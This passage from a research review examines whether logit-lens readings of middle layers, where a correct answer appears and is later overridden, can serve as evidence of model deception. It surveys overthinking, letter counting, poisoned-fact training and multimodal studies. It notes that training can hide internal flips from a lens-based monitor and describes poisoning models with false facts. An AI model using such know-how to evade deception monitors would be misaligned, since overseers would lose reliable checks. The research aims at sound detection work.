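Premises 1 and 2 can fail independently. A faulty readout can miss information that is present as well as show information that isn't. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) gives an example of missed information, using prompts about emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Under the logit lens, the word for the right emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth until layer 22 and jumped to the top two at layer 23, although a probe's ability to identify the emotion had already levelled off at layer 20. A flat trajectory therefore doesn't prove that the middle layers lack an answer. Agreement among lenses gives only limited reassurance because the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all end in the same unembedding and can miss anything that has no single-token name.

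The same experiment is relevant to premise 2. The probe read the emotion best at layer 27, but adding an emotion vector steered the model most effectively around layer 19. The paper argues that the model's choice of word is fixed by layer 27, and adding a vector there no longer changes it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a related mismatch in Gemma-2-2B. The tuned lens read some facts from the middle layers much better than the logit lens did, but it identified the best layer for steering only for facts about geography. How well a lens reads a layer is therefore a poor guide to how the model uses that layer.

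To test directly whether a model uses what a lens reads, researchers remove the decoded direction and check whether the answer changes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) erased the direction of the answer token at four depths. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23 per cent of cases on a set of mathematics problems. On logic questions, the figure was up to 38 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 55 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter version. The models evidently use what the lens reads in some of these cases. In many others, the erasure made no difference to correctness, which leaves the question open because models often have other ways to reach the same answer. These rates describe whole sets of questions, so they cannot establish whether a model used any particular reading. Testing the refund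 case would require erasing or replacing the "Yes" found at layer 2 in that same run and checking whether the reply changes.

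## Answers that are right midway and wrong at the end

The refund case is invented, but real models sometimes lose a correct answer before the output. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) demonstrated this in *Overthinking the Truth*, the starting point for most later work. They conjectured that a model shown misleading examples represents the right answer internally but imitates the examples and outputs the wrong one. They call it "overthinking" when decoding from a middle layer is more accurate than running the whole model. Other researchers have since reported similar trajectories in models that miscount letters, follow a caption that contradicts an image, or repeat falsehoods from their training data. These cases test premise 3, that the late change suppresses the earlier answer rather than refining it. They also show how much of the pattern can arise without any motive.

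### Wrong examples and critical layers

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt (few-shot learning). The prompt might list film reviews, each labeled "Positive" or "Negative", and end with an unlabeled review. Halawi and colleagues compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with permuted labels, where a fixed rule swaps the classes so that every favorable review is labeled "Negative" and every unfavorable one "Positive". They tested 11 models, with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, on 14 datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, logical inference and topic.

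With 40 examples in the prompt, permuted labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by 28 percentage points. The model could have been following the false rule in the examples or just making more random errors. The researchers checked this on tasks with more than two classes, where random errors would be spread over all the wrong labels. Instead, GPT-J chose the false rule's label about twice as often as it did without examples.

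They then applied the logit lens at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and permuted labels. At what they call the critical layers, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones. They locate this separation at the layer where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J this was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, and in Llama-2-7B it was between layers 13 and 17.

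If the late layers turn right answers into wrong ones, removing those layers should raise accuracy. The table gives average accuracy with permuted labels, in per cent, after the researchers zeroed the late layers entirely, only their attention, or only their MLPs. The late layers are those after layer 30 in GPT2-XL, 16 in GPT-J and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

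| | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

GPT-J gains ten points, and removing only its late attention gives nearly all of that gain. GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, gains less than one standard error, and removing only its late attention does not help at all. GPT-NeoX cut after layer 27 did beat the full model on 14 of 16 tasks (the 14 datasets and two toy tasks), so the effect may be more consistent than the small average gain suggests. Still, the clear evidence that late attention is responsible comes mainly from GPT-J, with weaker support from GPT2-XL.

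Even in GPT-J, the false examples reduced accuracy at the middle layers. With its late layers removed, the model scored 64.0 per cent with correct labels and 47.7 per cent with permuted ones, so more than half of the original 28-point gap was already present at layer 16. The ten-point gain from removing the late layers implies that at least a tenth of the answers were right at layer 16 and wrong at the end, but not that most of the wrong answers had once been right.

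On two-class tasks, Halawi and colleagues count an answer as right when the correct label's probability exceeds its median over the dataset, even if the other label is more probable. They do this because models often lean towards one label whatever the input. Without this calibration, the early readings were much noisier, although GPT-J still showed overthinking on most datasets. The wording of the prompt also mattered, and on one set of film reviews accuracy rose and then fell under only 10 of 15 prompt formats.

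### Heads that copy labels

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier passage resembling the current one and copies what followed it. Halawi and colleagues suspected that some late heads copy wrong labels this way. In one of their toy prompts, which asks for the category of "beet", such a head attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", which are all "sport", and raises the score of "sport".

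They call this a false induction head, and they searched for such heads with a score. Let $x$ be the new input, $x_i$ and $y_i$ the earlier inputs and their labels, and $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ the attention that head $h$ pays to label $y_i$ when it processes $x$. With $K$ possible labels, the score is

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,\text{other class}} \text{Att}^h(x,y_i)$$

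A head's score is high when the head attends to labels that follow inputs of the same true class as $x$, and low when it attends to other labels. Scores stayed low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers.

The researchers picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J on the toy task, about 1 per cent of all its heads, and set their outputs to zero. Over the 14 real datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by 38.9 per cent on average. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points, and removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap. When they decoded each head's output, they found that the five heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, while for random heads the difference averaged roughly zero.

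This is good causal evidence, and because the heads were chosen using a toy task, the choice wasn't fitted to the datasets where removing them helped. The other 61 per cent of the gap remains unexplained. Some of it may come from heads that the search missed. Zeroing a head can also do damage, because it gives later layers vectors unlike any they received in training.

Whether the late change is suppression depends on what counts as the right answer to the prompt. If forty examples consistently label good reviews "Negative", the pattern can reasonably be taken as a rule, and a model that follows it is arguably correct. The late change would then be refinement. Halawi and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the model treats the labels as arbitrary symbols. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", the middle layers did no better than chance. The midway answer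 therefore depends on the ordinary meaning of the labels, but the late layers may still apply a rule learned from the prompt.

Results with random labels are better evidence against refinement. Random labels contain no rule to learn, yet they lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 points, and stopping early still helped. In that setting, the late layers replace some good answers with worse ones, with no benefit in return. They may do the same even with correct examples, since Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets. The benefit depends on the stopping point, because GPT-J lost 1.5 points on average when they stopped it after layer 16.

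These errors don't require a motive. Copying the label of the most similar example is useful when the examples are right but harmful when they are wrong. Nothing in the mechanism represents a listener or what the listener will believe. Premise 3 may hold for some of these answers, but they don't support premise 4, that suppression marks deception.

### Miscounting letters

Halawi and colleagues put the falsehood into the prompt, but Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied errors that models make without misleading input. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". They conclude that the models often compute the correct count, but a few late components then suppress it.

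The models did little better or worse than guessing, which would score 33 per cent because the answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common in the test. Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" nearly every time, whereas Llama models spread their answers about evenly over the three counts.

The first evidence offered that the models nonetheless compute the count comes from linear probes. At the last token of the word, the probes identified how many times a letter occurs with over 80 per cent accuracy in most layers, on words that were not in their training data, so the vectors clearly carry information about spelling. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each letter, so a probe could succeed even if the model had never singled out the letter that the prompt asks about. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was lower at every depth.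 To answer, a model has to pick out the letter, bring its count to that position and turn it into a digit, and near-chance accuracy does not show that it completes these steps.

The evidence for suppression comes from the logit lens. For about 100 wrong answers, Datta and colleagues tracked the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention widened this gap by about 9 points and its MLP by about 8, and the MLP one layer earlier added another 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for almost all of the widening, at about 7.5 points.

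However, the gap was bound to widen on wrong answers. It starts near zero, in layers where no digit has much probability yet, and must end above zero because the model's answer is by definition the more probable one at the output. The gap can therefore grow even if the right count is never the more probable answer at any layer. An MLP that made "1" more probable on every prompt would produce the same curve, and on words where the letter occurs once, it would be raising the probability of the right answer.

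The activation patching experiment can't settle whether the models compute the count, because of how Datta and colleagues chose the prompts. They kept a pair only if the right count had a higher logit on the first prompt than the average of its two main rivals, and only if changing the word or the letter reduced that lead by more than 0.5. This makes sense for locating components that carry the count, but it restricts the experiment to prompts on which the model already leans towards the right count, while the claim is about prompts the model gets wrong. Even on the selected prompts, the researchers found no attention heads that specialise in passing the count along.

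So these experiments show that the models have the information needed for an answer, but not that they had formed a complete answer for the late layers to suppress.

### Miscounting words

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked models to count the word "apple" in a list that contained it ten times. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14, while Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B answer correctly. Probes recover the true count almost perfectly from the two Llama models. Venkatesh concludes that these models represent the count correctly and that one late MLP overwrites it. But a longer list also makes the prompt longer, so the probes may partly be detecting the prompt's length.

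Llama-3.2-1B fits the conclusion poorly. An MLP in layer 14 changes the top number under the logit lens to 8, but the number that enters the layer is 12 whether the list contains 8 words or 15, so the MLP replaces one wrong answer with another. Zeroing the MLP changed some outputs but did not correct any of the wrong counts that Venkatesh tested.

The larger model comes closer to showing suppression. For ten words, the lens shows the correct 10 at layers 24 and 25, and then an MLP in layer 26 makes 14 the top prediction. But the lens also shows 10 at those layers for lists of 11 and 12 words. When Venkatesh replaced the MLP's output with its average from another counting task, the model answered 9 for nine words and 11 for eleven, but it also answered 11 for ten and 13 for twelve. With the MLP neutralised, some information about the count seems to reach the output, but not enough to restore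 the right answer reliably.

Llama-3.2-3B counted all ten correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words instead of spaces. This makes an attempt to mislead very unlikely, and a habit tied to the list's format explains the error much better.

### The pull of common words

Datta and colleagues suggest that models answer "1" so often because, in ordinary text, a letter that appears in a word usually appears once. How often an answer appears in text might also explain why models get factual questions wrong when the right answer is decodable midway. Ruscio and Thompson examined this in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026).

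They looked at questions on which the first token of the right answer did not rank first at the output. They call a failure readable if, somewhere between 40 and 90 per cent of the model's depth, that token reached a higher probability than any of up to eight decoys ever did. The decoys were correct answers to other questions of the same type. Under the logit lens, 23 to 42 per cent of failures were readable. A control probe trained on random labels flagged 10 to 15 per cent. Being readable is a weaker condition than being right midway, because a token can beat eight decoys without ranking first. Whether a failure is readable also depends on the decoder, and the logit lens, a tuned lens and a trained probe agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of failures.

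To measure the pull of common words, Ruscio and Thompson split the final margin in two. Let $w_a$ be the row of the unembedding for the right token and $w_b$ the row for its strongest rival. Write the final vector, after normalisation, as its average over all questions, $\bar h$, plus what is particular to this question, $\Delta h$. The margin is then

$$M = (w_a - w_b)\cdot \bar h \;+\; (w_a - w_b)\cdot \Delta h$$

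The first term is a general bias towards certain tokens that does not depend on the question. It favoured the wrong token in 67 to 82 per cent of failures, and it tends to give higher scores to tokens that are more common in text (a correlation of about 0.5). A common name therefore tends to start with a higher score, and the evidence specific to the question may be too weak to overcome it.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. When the researchers removed the direction associated with frequency from the final vector, the right token came first in 1.7 to 5.4 per cent of failures. Raising the right token's score to the level typical of successful answers put it first in 83 to 92 per cent, but this edit requires knowing the answer in advance, and most of the full answers were still wrong.

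In another comparison, the researchers matched readable failures with unreadable ones that had similar final margins and applied the same kind of edit to both. The readable failures recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points. This counts against the idea that the model had finished the answer and held it back, since such answers should have been easier to recover.

Erasing the right token's direction at the layer where it was most readable lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, which supports premise 2, that the model uses what is read midway. The evidence for premise 3 is weaker, because the right answer seems to lose mostly for lack of support, without any component having to suppress it. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating a decodable answer as a belief.

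### Text against image and sound

Models that take both images and text provide a stronger example of a complete answer that ranks first midway but is not the final output. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) pairs images with short descriptions that each contain one false statement. In one example, the image shows a yellow banana beside brown donuts, but the text describes the banana as brown. When asked for the banana's colour, the open vision-language model LLaVA-1.6 answers "brown". Under the lens, "yellow" ranks first around layers 19 to 21 and then falls to about tenth place.

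The researchers built 5,969 such cases. For each model's layer-by-layer analysis, they kept only the cases that the model had answered correctly five times out of five when the description was accurate. This shows that the model can see the relevant detail, whereas the letter-counting experiments did not show that the model could determine the count. When LLaVA-1.6 answered incorrectly, the visual answer on average led the textual one through the early and middle layers, then lost its lead in the late layers.

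Sharp late changes occur in correct answers as well as wrong ones. Li and colleagues located the sharpest change in each run using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between neighbouring layers. It came at similar depths in correct and wrong answers, but its direction differed. The margin moved towards the text in 85 per cent of the wrong answers. It moved towards the image or held steady in 89 per cent of the correct answers given despite a false description, and in 91 per cent of those given with an accurate one. A detector that reacts only to the size of a late change would therefore flag many correct answers. In some runs, the late layers even replace a wrong answer with the right one.

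These percentages are less predictive than they sound. The researchers sorted the runs by their final answers, and a run that ends with the text ahead has probably moved towards the text at some point. Margins that drifted randomly from layer to layer would show a similar association. The visual answer's midway lead in the failed runs is more informative, though some of that lead could come from lens bias.

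Li and colleagues also tried to restore the lost answers without knowing which were right. Let $w^*$ be the top word at the layer of sharpest change, $D$ its probability there and $\rho$ the share of that probability that survives to the output, capped at 1. They mix the logits of the two layers:

$$\lambda = D\,(1-\rho), \qquad s' = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{final}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{change}}$$

If a word has a probability of 0.8 at the change and 0.08 at the output, then $\rho$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.72, so the earlier layer dominates. If the word keeps its probability, $\lambda$ is zero and nothing changes. On the full set of misleading descriptions, this method raised LLaVA-1.6 from 42.4 to 49.5 per cent and the stronger Qwen3-VL from 75.6 to 77.4 per cent. *DoLa*, which favours words whose probability grows in the late layers, improved some models but lowered InstructBLIP from 39.6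 to 32.7 per cent.

The gains support the view that some of the overridden answers were complete and correct, so premise 3 is more plausible here than in the counting studies. However, most errors remained, and mixing logits doesn't identify the components that caused the override. The request is also slightly ambiguous, because a prompt that supplies a description may seem to invite its use. Li and colleagues suggest that the late layers are biased towards text because the underlying language model trained on far more text than images. They haven't tested this explanation, but it doesn't require any intention to deceive. The false text here is part of the context and doesn't involve the social pressure of a user insisting on a mistaken view.

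The same kind of loss occurs in a system where deception is not a plausible explanation. *When Less Is More?* (2026) examines a speech recogniser transcribing Sardinian. The recogniser identified some speech sounds correctly at layer 22 or 23 but got them wrong at layer 24, the last. The paper suggests that the deepest layers impose general regularities and lose phonetic detail in the process.

Not all errors follow this pattern. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) traces 73 wrong answers in a model that takes sound and text. In 59 per cent of them, the wrong concept took the lead within the first fifth of the network. A monitor that detects only the loss of a correct answer would miss errors like these.

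### Facts overwritten by training

In the cases so far, either the prompt or a habit from ordinary training pulled the model towards the wrong answer. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, deliberately caused errors by continuing to train Qwen2.5 models on false statements, for example that the tiger is the fastest animal. They tested 52 facts and varied the share of false statements in the training text. At a share of 10 per cent, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to about 30 per cent of the time at a share of 50 per cent, and to more than 55 per cent of the time at a share of 90 per cent or more.

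The most striking example is the question about the fastest animal. In the poisoned model with 3 billion parameters, "Cheetah" led "Tiger" through about 70 per cent of the 36 layers. Its lead then collapsed, and "Tiger" overtook it around layer 28 and finished 11.5 logits ahead. Churina and colleagues infer that the model retrieved the correct fact but failed to maintain it.

One reason for doubt is that the curve's lead for "Cheetah" was largest, at about +18 logits, before the first layer had run. Attention had not yet run, so the vector at the last position held only the prompt's last token and could not contain the answer. The +18 must come from how the lens scores these two words for that token. Some of the lead in the following layers may have the same source, and a difference-in-differences with a matched question whose answer is "Tiger" would help show how much.

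The pattern also varies greatly between questions. On a question about the zebra, the false answer "okapi" took the lead as early as layer 9. Averaged over all 52 questions, the right answers had no lead in the fully poisoned model's middle layers, where the margin was around −0.5 and varied widely. Only the late fall in the margin, to an average of −7.3, held up across the set. So the claim that correct preferences last through most of the network describes one question and can't be generalised to the poisoned model as a whole.

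Churina and colleagues also copied vectors from a clean model into the poisoned one at the last position. This restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8 per cent of cases and worked best in the upper layers. But a vector copied in near the output brings the clean model's answer with it, so this result can't show that the poisoned model still had the right answer. It shows only that the late vectors differ between the two models.

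Premise 3 is thus doubtful for most of these questions. The errors came from the researchers, who supplied the falsehoods and trained the model to reproduce them. If training replaced the old fact, the model is honest but deluded in the sense of *Truthful AI*, because it states what it now believes. When the researchers gave early poisoned models their own false answers and asked for reasons, the models responded fluently, saying for example that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. This is weak evidence of a changed belief, since the request already contained the answer to defend. A test in Russian suggests that the replacement was incomplete. The models increasingly gave the false answer in English, but when asked the same questions in Russian, they more often gave an answer that was neither the true one nor the false one.

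## Answers that are wrong midway and right at the end

Sometimes the middle layers favour a wrong answer and the later layers replace it with the right one. Someone who doesn't know the correct answer can't distinguish this from a change from right to wrong. A monitor that flags every late change would therefore also flag honest, correct answers. How much this matters depends on how common these late corrections are and what causes them.

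### Late correction in matched pairs

*Wrong Before Right* provides the most detailed evidence. One independent researcher, Deng, wrote it, and all but one training experiment relies on single runs. Deng wrote 278 pairs of short contexts with opposite correct answers. For example, one context might state that a shop is open on Sundays and the other that it is closed.

Deng tested 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each answered at least 97 per cent of the pairs correctly, but their middle layers often leaned towards the wrong answer. Deng calls the largest such lean, measured by difference-in-differences, the "wrong-dip". Because this is the worst point across many layers, random fluctuations around zero would also produce some dip.

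A transplant test gives better evidence that the middle layers really do lean towards the wrong word. When Deng copied middle-layer vectors into a neutral prompt, they pushed the output towards that word in all 12 Qwen2.5 models. The same vectors had led to the right answer in their original runs, so the later layers in those runs must have added something that changed the outcome.

The transplants also showed that the logit lens can be misleading. For Llama-3-8B, the dip was 0.72 when measured with the lens but 0.023 when measured with the transplant, about one thirtieth as much. Some of the difference may arise because the model need not use the vector in the neutral prompt as it did in the original. Even so, anyone relying on the lens alone would have inferred a large internal error that barely affects the model's output.

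Deng then compared base models, which continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The table shows how much the dip, measured by transplant, changed with instruction tuning.

| Model | Change in dip | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | no |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | no |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | yes |
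| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | yes |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | no |

Tuning clearly enlarged the dip in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters. Deng reports that it slightly reduced the dip in Llama-3-8B, but a change of that strength would arise by chance in about 2 per cent of single tests, and Deng ran nine. It is safer to conclude only that tuning did not enlarge the dip in Llama-3. In either case, the tuned and base models were almost equally accurate, so their answers did not reveal the internal difference.

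If the last layers correct errors in the middle ones, weakening the last layers should expose those errors. Deng scaled down what the last 15 per cent of layers add to the residual stream. When this contribution was removed entirely, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the original pairs fell only from 98 to 95 per cent, but the failures were concentrated in pairs with deep dips. The contrast was sharper on 200 further pairs about role binding (who did what to whom), where 29.3 per cent of answers flipped in the third of pairs with the deepest dips, against 3.4 per cent in the third with the shallowest.

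This is good evidence that some right answers depend on the last layers. But about 70 per cent of the high-dip answers in role binding survived, so in most cases the correction either happened earlier or happened in another way. Deep dips may also mark hard questions, whose answers any damage to the network would disrupt. Deng checked this by quantizing the models, which stores all their weights less precisely, and found that the resulting failures were unrelated to the dip. However, pruning the middle layers did cause failures in high-dip pairs, so the dip does not specifically identify answers that the last layers correct.

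A developer could use further training to enlarge or shrink the dip without visibly changing the model's answers. When Deng trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B only to give right answers, it reached 100 per cent accuracy on new test pairs, and its dip grew from 0.129 to 0.360. When Deng added a penalty for favouring the wrong answer in the middle layers, accuracy was also 100 per cent, but the dip fell to 0.043.

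Deng also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse their preferences, and both learned to do so perfectly. Qwen seems to have kept its old preference in the middle layers and reversed it late, whereas Llama changed the preference in the middle layers. If a developer trained both models to give the same false answer, a monitor looking for late flips might catch only one of them. This is a problem for premise 5, that the inference holds in new models.

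### Tempting answers first

The wrong answer that leads early is often a tempting one. In *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* (2024), Hu and Franke gave language models cognitive reflection tasks, which are puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer for the price of the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Using the logit lens, they found signs that the intuitive answer was ahead in early layers even when the model's output was correct.

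That study was exploratory. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, followed it up with 18 language models and more controlled questions. For the capital of Illinois, for example, the right answer is Springfield and the tempting one is Chicago. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the tempting one at layer $\ell$, and let $m$ be its lowest value across the layers. If $m$ is negative, their "change of mind" score is

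$$\text{CoM} = \min(0, \Delta_L) - m$$

and otherwise it is zero. If Chicago leads by 3 at its strongest and Springfield leads by 2 at the output, the score is 3. If Chicago still leads by 1 at the output, the score is 2, so a positive score need not mean that the answer flipped.

Scores were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but not for logic puzzles or sentences that contradict gender stereotypes. They also depended on model size. On questions about capitals, the small GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, OLMo-2 13B switched from the tempting city to the right one, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 favoured the right one throughout.

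It is less clear that the early answer is an intuition. The comparison questions use countries such as France, where the capital is also the most famous city. In the tempting questions, the wrong city is the most populous in its state or country, and probably appears in text more often than the capital. A general bias towards common words, like the one Ruscio and Thompson measured at the output, could produce the same contrast between the two sets of questions.

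Hu and colleagues also asked people many of the same questions and recorded how accurately and quickly they responded. In many cases, the models' trajectories helped predict human accuracy and hesitation better than the models' final probabilities alone. This suggests that a late change often reflects the difficulty of the question. People also change their answers without deceiving anyone, for example by typing "Chicago" and then correcting it to "Springfield".

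Many early readings are just common tokens rather than intuitions about the answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to ordinary encyclopedia text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first in over 75 per cent of cases, compared with about a third at the output. By the last layer, about 80 per cent of these early top tokens had been replaced. Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing and then refining. Part of the pattern may come from the tuned lens's bias towards common outputs in early layers, although they concluded from checks on the lens that the guesses are real.

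Tasks with a fixed set of possible answers show another pattern. On multiple-choice questions, Pythia-6.9B first brought the letters A, B, C and D to the top ranks, then kept switching between them, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On film reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer. When the model correctly classifies a negative review, its top prediction can therefore switch from "positive" to "negative" very late, even though the middle layers' "positive" was only a default.

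To check this account without a lens, Gupta and colleagues copied vectors from the film-review task into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied early vectors, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied later ones. The early vectors evidently had not determined even the kind of answer the model would give, so it makes little sense to treat their top-ranked option as the model's view.

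### Yes and no under image noise

Predictions can also change several times when the evidence is weak. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models to say in one word whether an image contained a given kind of object. They added noise or blur to the images and used a tuned lens to track the probability of "yes".

The readings fluctuated considerably in the early and middle layers. They flipped between "yes" and "no" from one layer to the next more often as the noise increased. They also flipped more often when the object was hard to notice, even in clean images.

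Strong noise pushed the final answers towards "no", but the probability of "yes" often stayed high in the middle layers. When the object is in the picture, this looks as if the model detected the object but answered "no" anyway. The noise is enough to explain the final "no", however, since an object that the model can barely detect may not justify a "yes". The "yes" in the middle layers could be a default, a first impression or partly an effect of the lens. Fedzechkina and colleagues interpret the flips between answers as prolonged deliberation, but counting flips does not show that the model is weighing evidence.

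### The ordinary work of the last layers

Even when a model has no error to correct, its last layers have to turn what it has computed into a specific next token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues call these last layers the "motor" regime, by analogy with the part of the brain that drives movement. They find that the middle layers, from about 38 to 92 per cent of depth, hold abstract concepts, and that the Jacobian lens's success at predicting the next token rises steeply after them.

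One prompt tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counts, the middle-layer readings include "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". In the last few layers, the readings change to the next token of the count. The model follows both parts of the instruction, and the gap arises because only the counting requires it to output a word at that point.

There is other evidence that finding an answer is separate from outputting it. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* deleted one layer at a time while a model answered a question about a recording. The output broke only when the last layer was deleted, but the answer's concept still appeared inside the model whichever layer was deleted.

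On a multiple-choice question, a model may compute which option is correct before it converts that option into a letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used patching to trace the choice of letter to attention in a few middle layers. Later layers, including a small number of specialised attention heads, then raised the probability of the letter already chosen.

Multilingual models also have to choose a language, as in the earlier example where "flower" gives way to a Chinese word. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises a common account in which early layers map the input into a shared space of concepts and late layers map the result into the output language. The words a lens finds in between vary by model. With Chinese input, *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found mostly English in the middle-to-upper layers of Llama-2, but a mixture of English, French, Spanish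 and other languages in BLOOM's. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) also reports a largely English-centred space that differs between models.

Late layers may also reduce confidence. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that the last layer of GPT-2 small lowers the score of the correct answer when the model is asked for a country's capital. The paper reports similar suppression in other models and interprets it as protection against overconfidence. Its explanation, that the last MLP favours "safe" predictions, was tested only within the GPT-2 family.

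Ordinary training would reward such caution, because it penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the one favoured by the middle layers is right 80 per cent of the time. If the model gives it a probability of 0.95, the average penalty is

$$-0.8\ln 0.95 - 0.2\ln 0.05 \approx 0.64$$

A late component that lowers the probability to 0.8 reduces the penalty to about 0.50. This is literally suppression, but it makes the model's probabilities more accurate.

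The last layers may also determine which answer the model gives. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) had five open models compute determinants and integrals step by step. They studied solutions in which the model's only mistake was a single wrong plus or minus sign. In the middle layers of every model, the sign that the model was about to write had no clear lead over the opposite sign and sometimes trailed it. The lead usually appeared in the last quarter of the layers, for right and wrong signs alike. The main exception was Gemma's correct signs in determinants, which mostly settled early.

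In Qwen-2.5-72B, layers 75 and 78 pushed towards a minus whether the correct sign was plus or minus. Layer 77 pushed towards a plus, most strongly when the model went on to write one. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model makes mistakes when nothing opposes its default minus.

### When the model has to read a wrong answer

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) makes a stronger claim of suppression. Marín gave four models 300 factual prompts, each with a right or wrong answer appended. For example, one prompt asks which number to dial for an ambulance in the United States, and the appended answer is either 911 or 999, the British number. Marín used the logit lens to track the right answer's share of the two answers' combined probability inside each model.

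When the appended answer was wrong, this share fell to 0.08 in the late layers of Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B. Marín concludes that these models retrieve the right answer and then actively suppress it. But the models did not choose the wrong answer, and the share was measured at the appended token, where the model predicts the next token. If the text already contains "999", there is little reason to predict "911" next.

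The results with right answers appended suggest a simpler explanation. The right answer's share rose to between 0.77 and 0.90, so in both cases the reading favoured whichever answer was already in the text. Marín acknowledges this tendency and compares it to confirmation bias. The logit lens can also simply return the input token, as Belrose and colleagues found in other models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model suppresses the truth while choosing its own answer.

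### Which answer does the model believe?

Treating the middle-layer answer as the model's belief and the output as its statement would make some correct answers count as dishonest. In the matched pairs, a Qwen model that leans towards "closed" midway and correctly answers that the shop is open would be stating the opposite of what it believed. Larger dips after instruction tuning would then mean that tuning had made the models less honest, though they were answering correctly and had no evident reason to mislead anyone.

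Taking the last layer as the belief doesn't work either, because the output would then always match the belief and a model could never lie. No fixed depth solves the problem, since models settle their answers at different points. In *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), four models answering short factual questions carried only a weak trace of the answer for the first half to two thirds of their layers. The answer then appeared at a single layer, in the same way whether it was right or wrong, so the models may have had no belief before that layer.

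Evidence of belief therefore has to come from outside the trajectory, as in Smolin and Wilder's test. In the refund case, the "Yes" in the middle layers is more likely to reflect a belief if the model also treats the refund as due when it drafts an internal report or calculates the company's debts.

This makes premise 3, that the late change is suppression and not refinement, harder to establish. Researchers who call the change "suppression" when the final answer is wrong and "correction" when it is right are classifying the result, not the mechanism. In the sign experiments, the same late layers produced both kinds of answer.

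Components also lower scores to counteract a bad default or reduce confidence, which is a further problem for premise 4, that such suppression marks deception. To support the premise, researchers would have to show that the late change depends on an incentive to mislead. In the refund case, they could keep the customer's record the same and remove the instruction to keep payouts low. If the model still replaced "Yes" with "No" in the same layers, the instruction would not explain the change.

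## Agreeing with a mistaken user and lying on instruction

A user who insists on a wrong answer pressures a model to say something false, and so does an instruction to lie. These cases are better tests than letter-counting errors because researchers can ask the same question with and without the pressure. If the model gives the false answer by overriding the right one, the right answer should be the top prediction in the middle layers and lose that position later in the same run.

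### A user's wrong opinion

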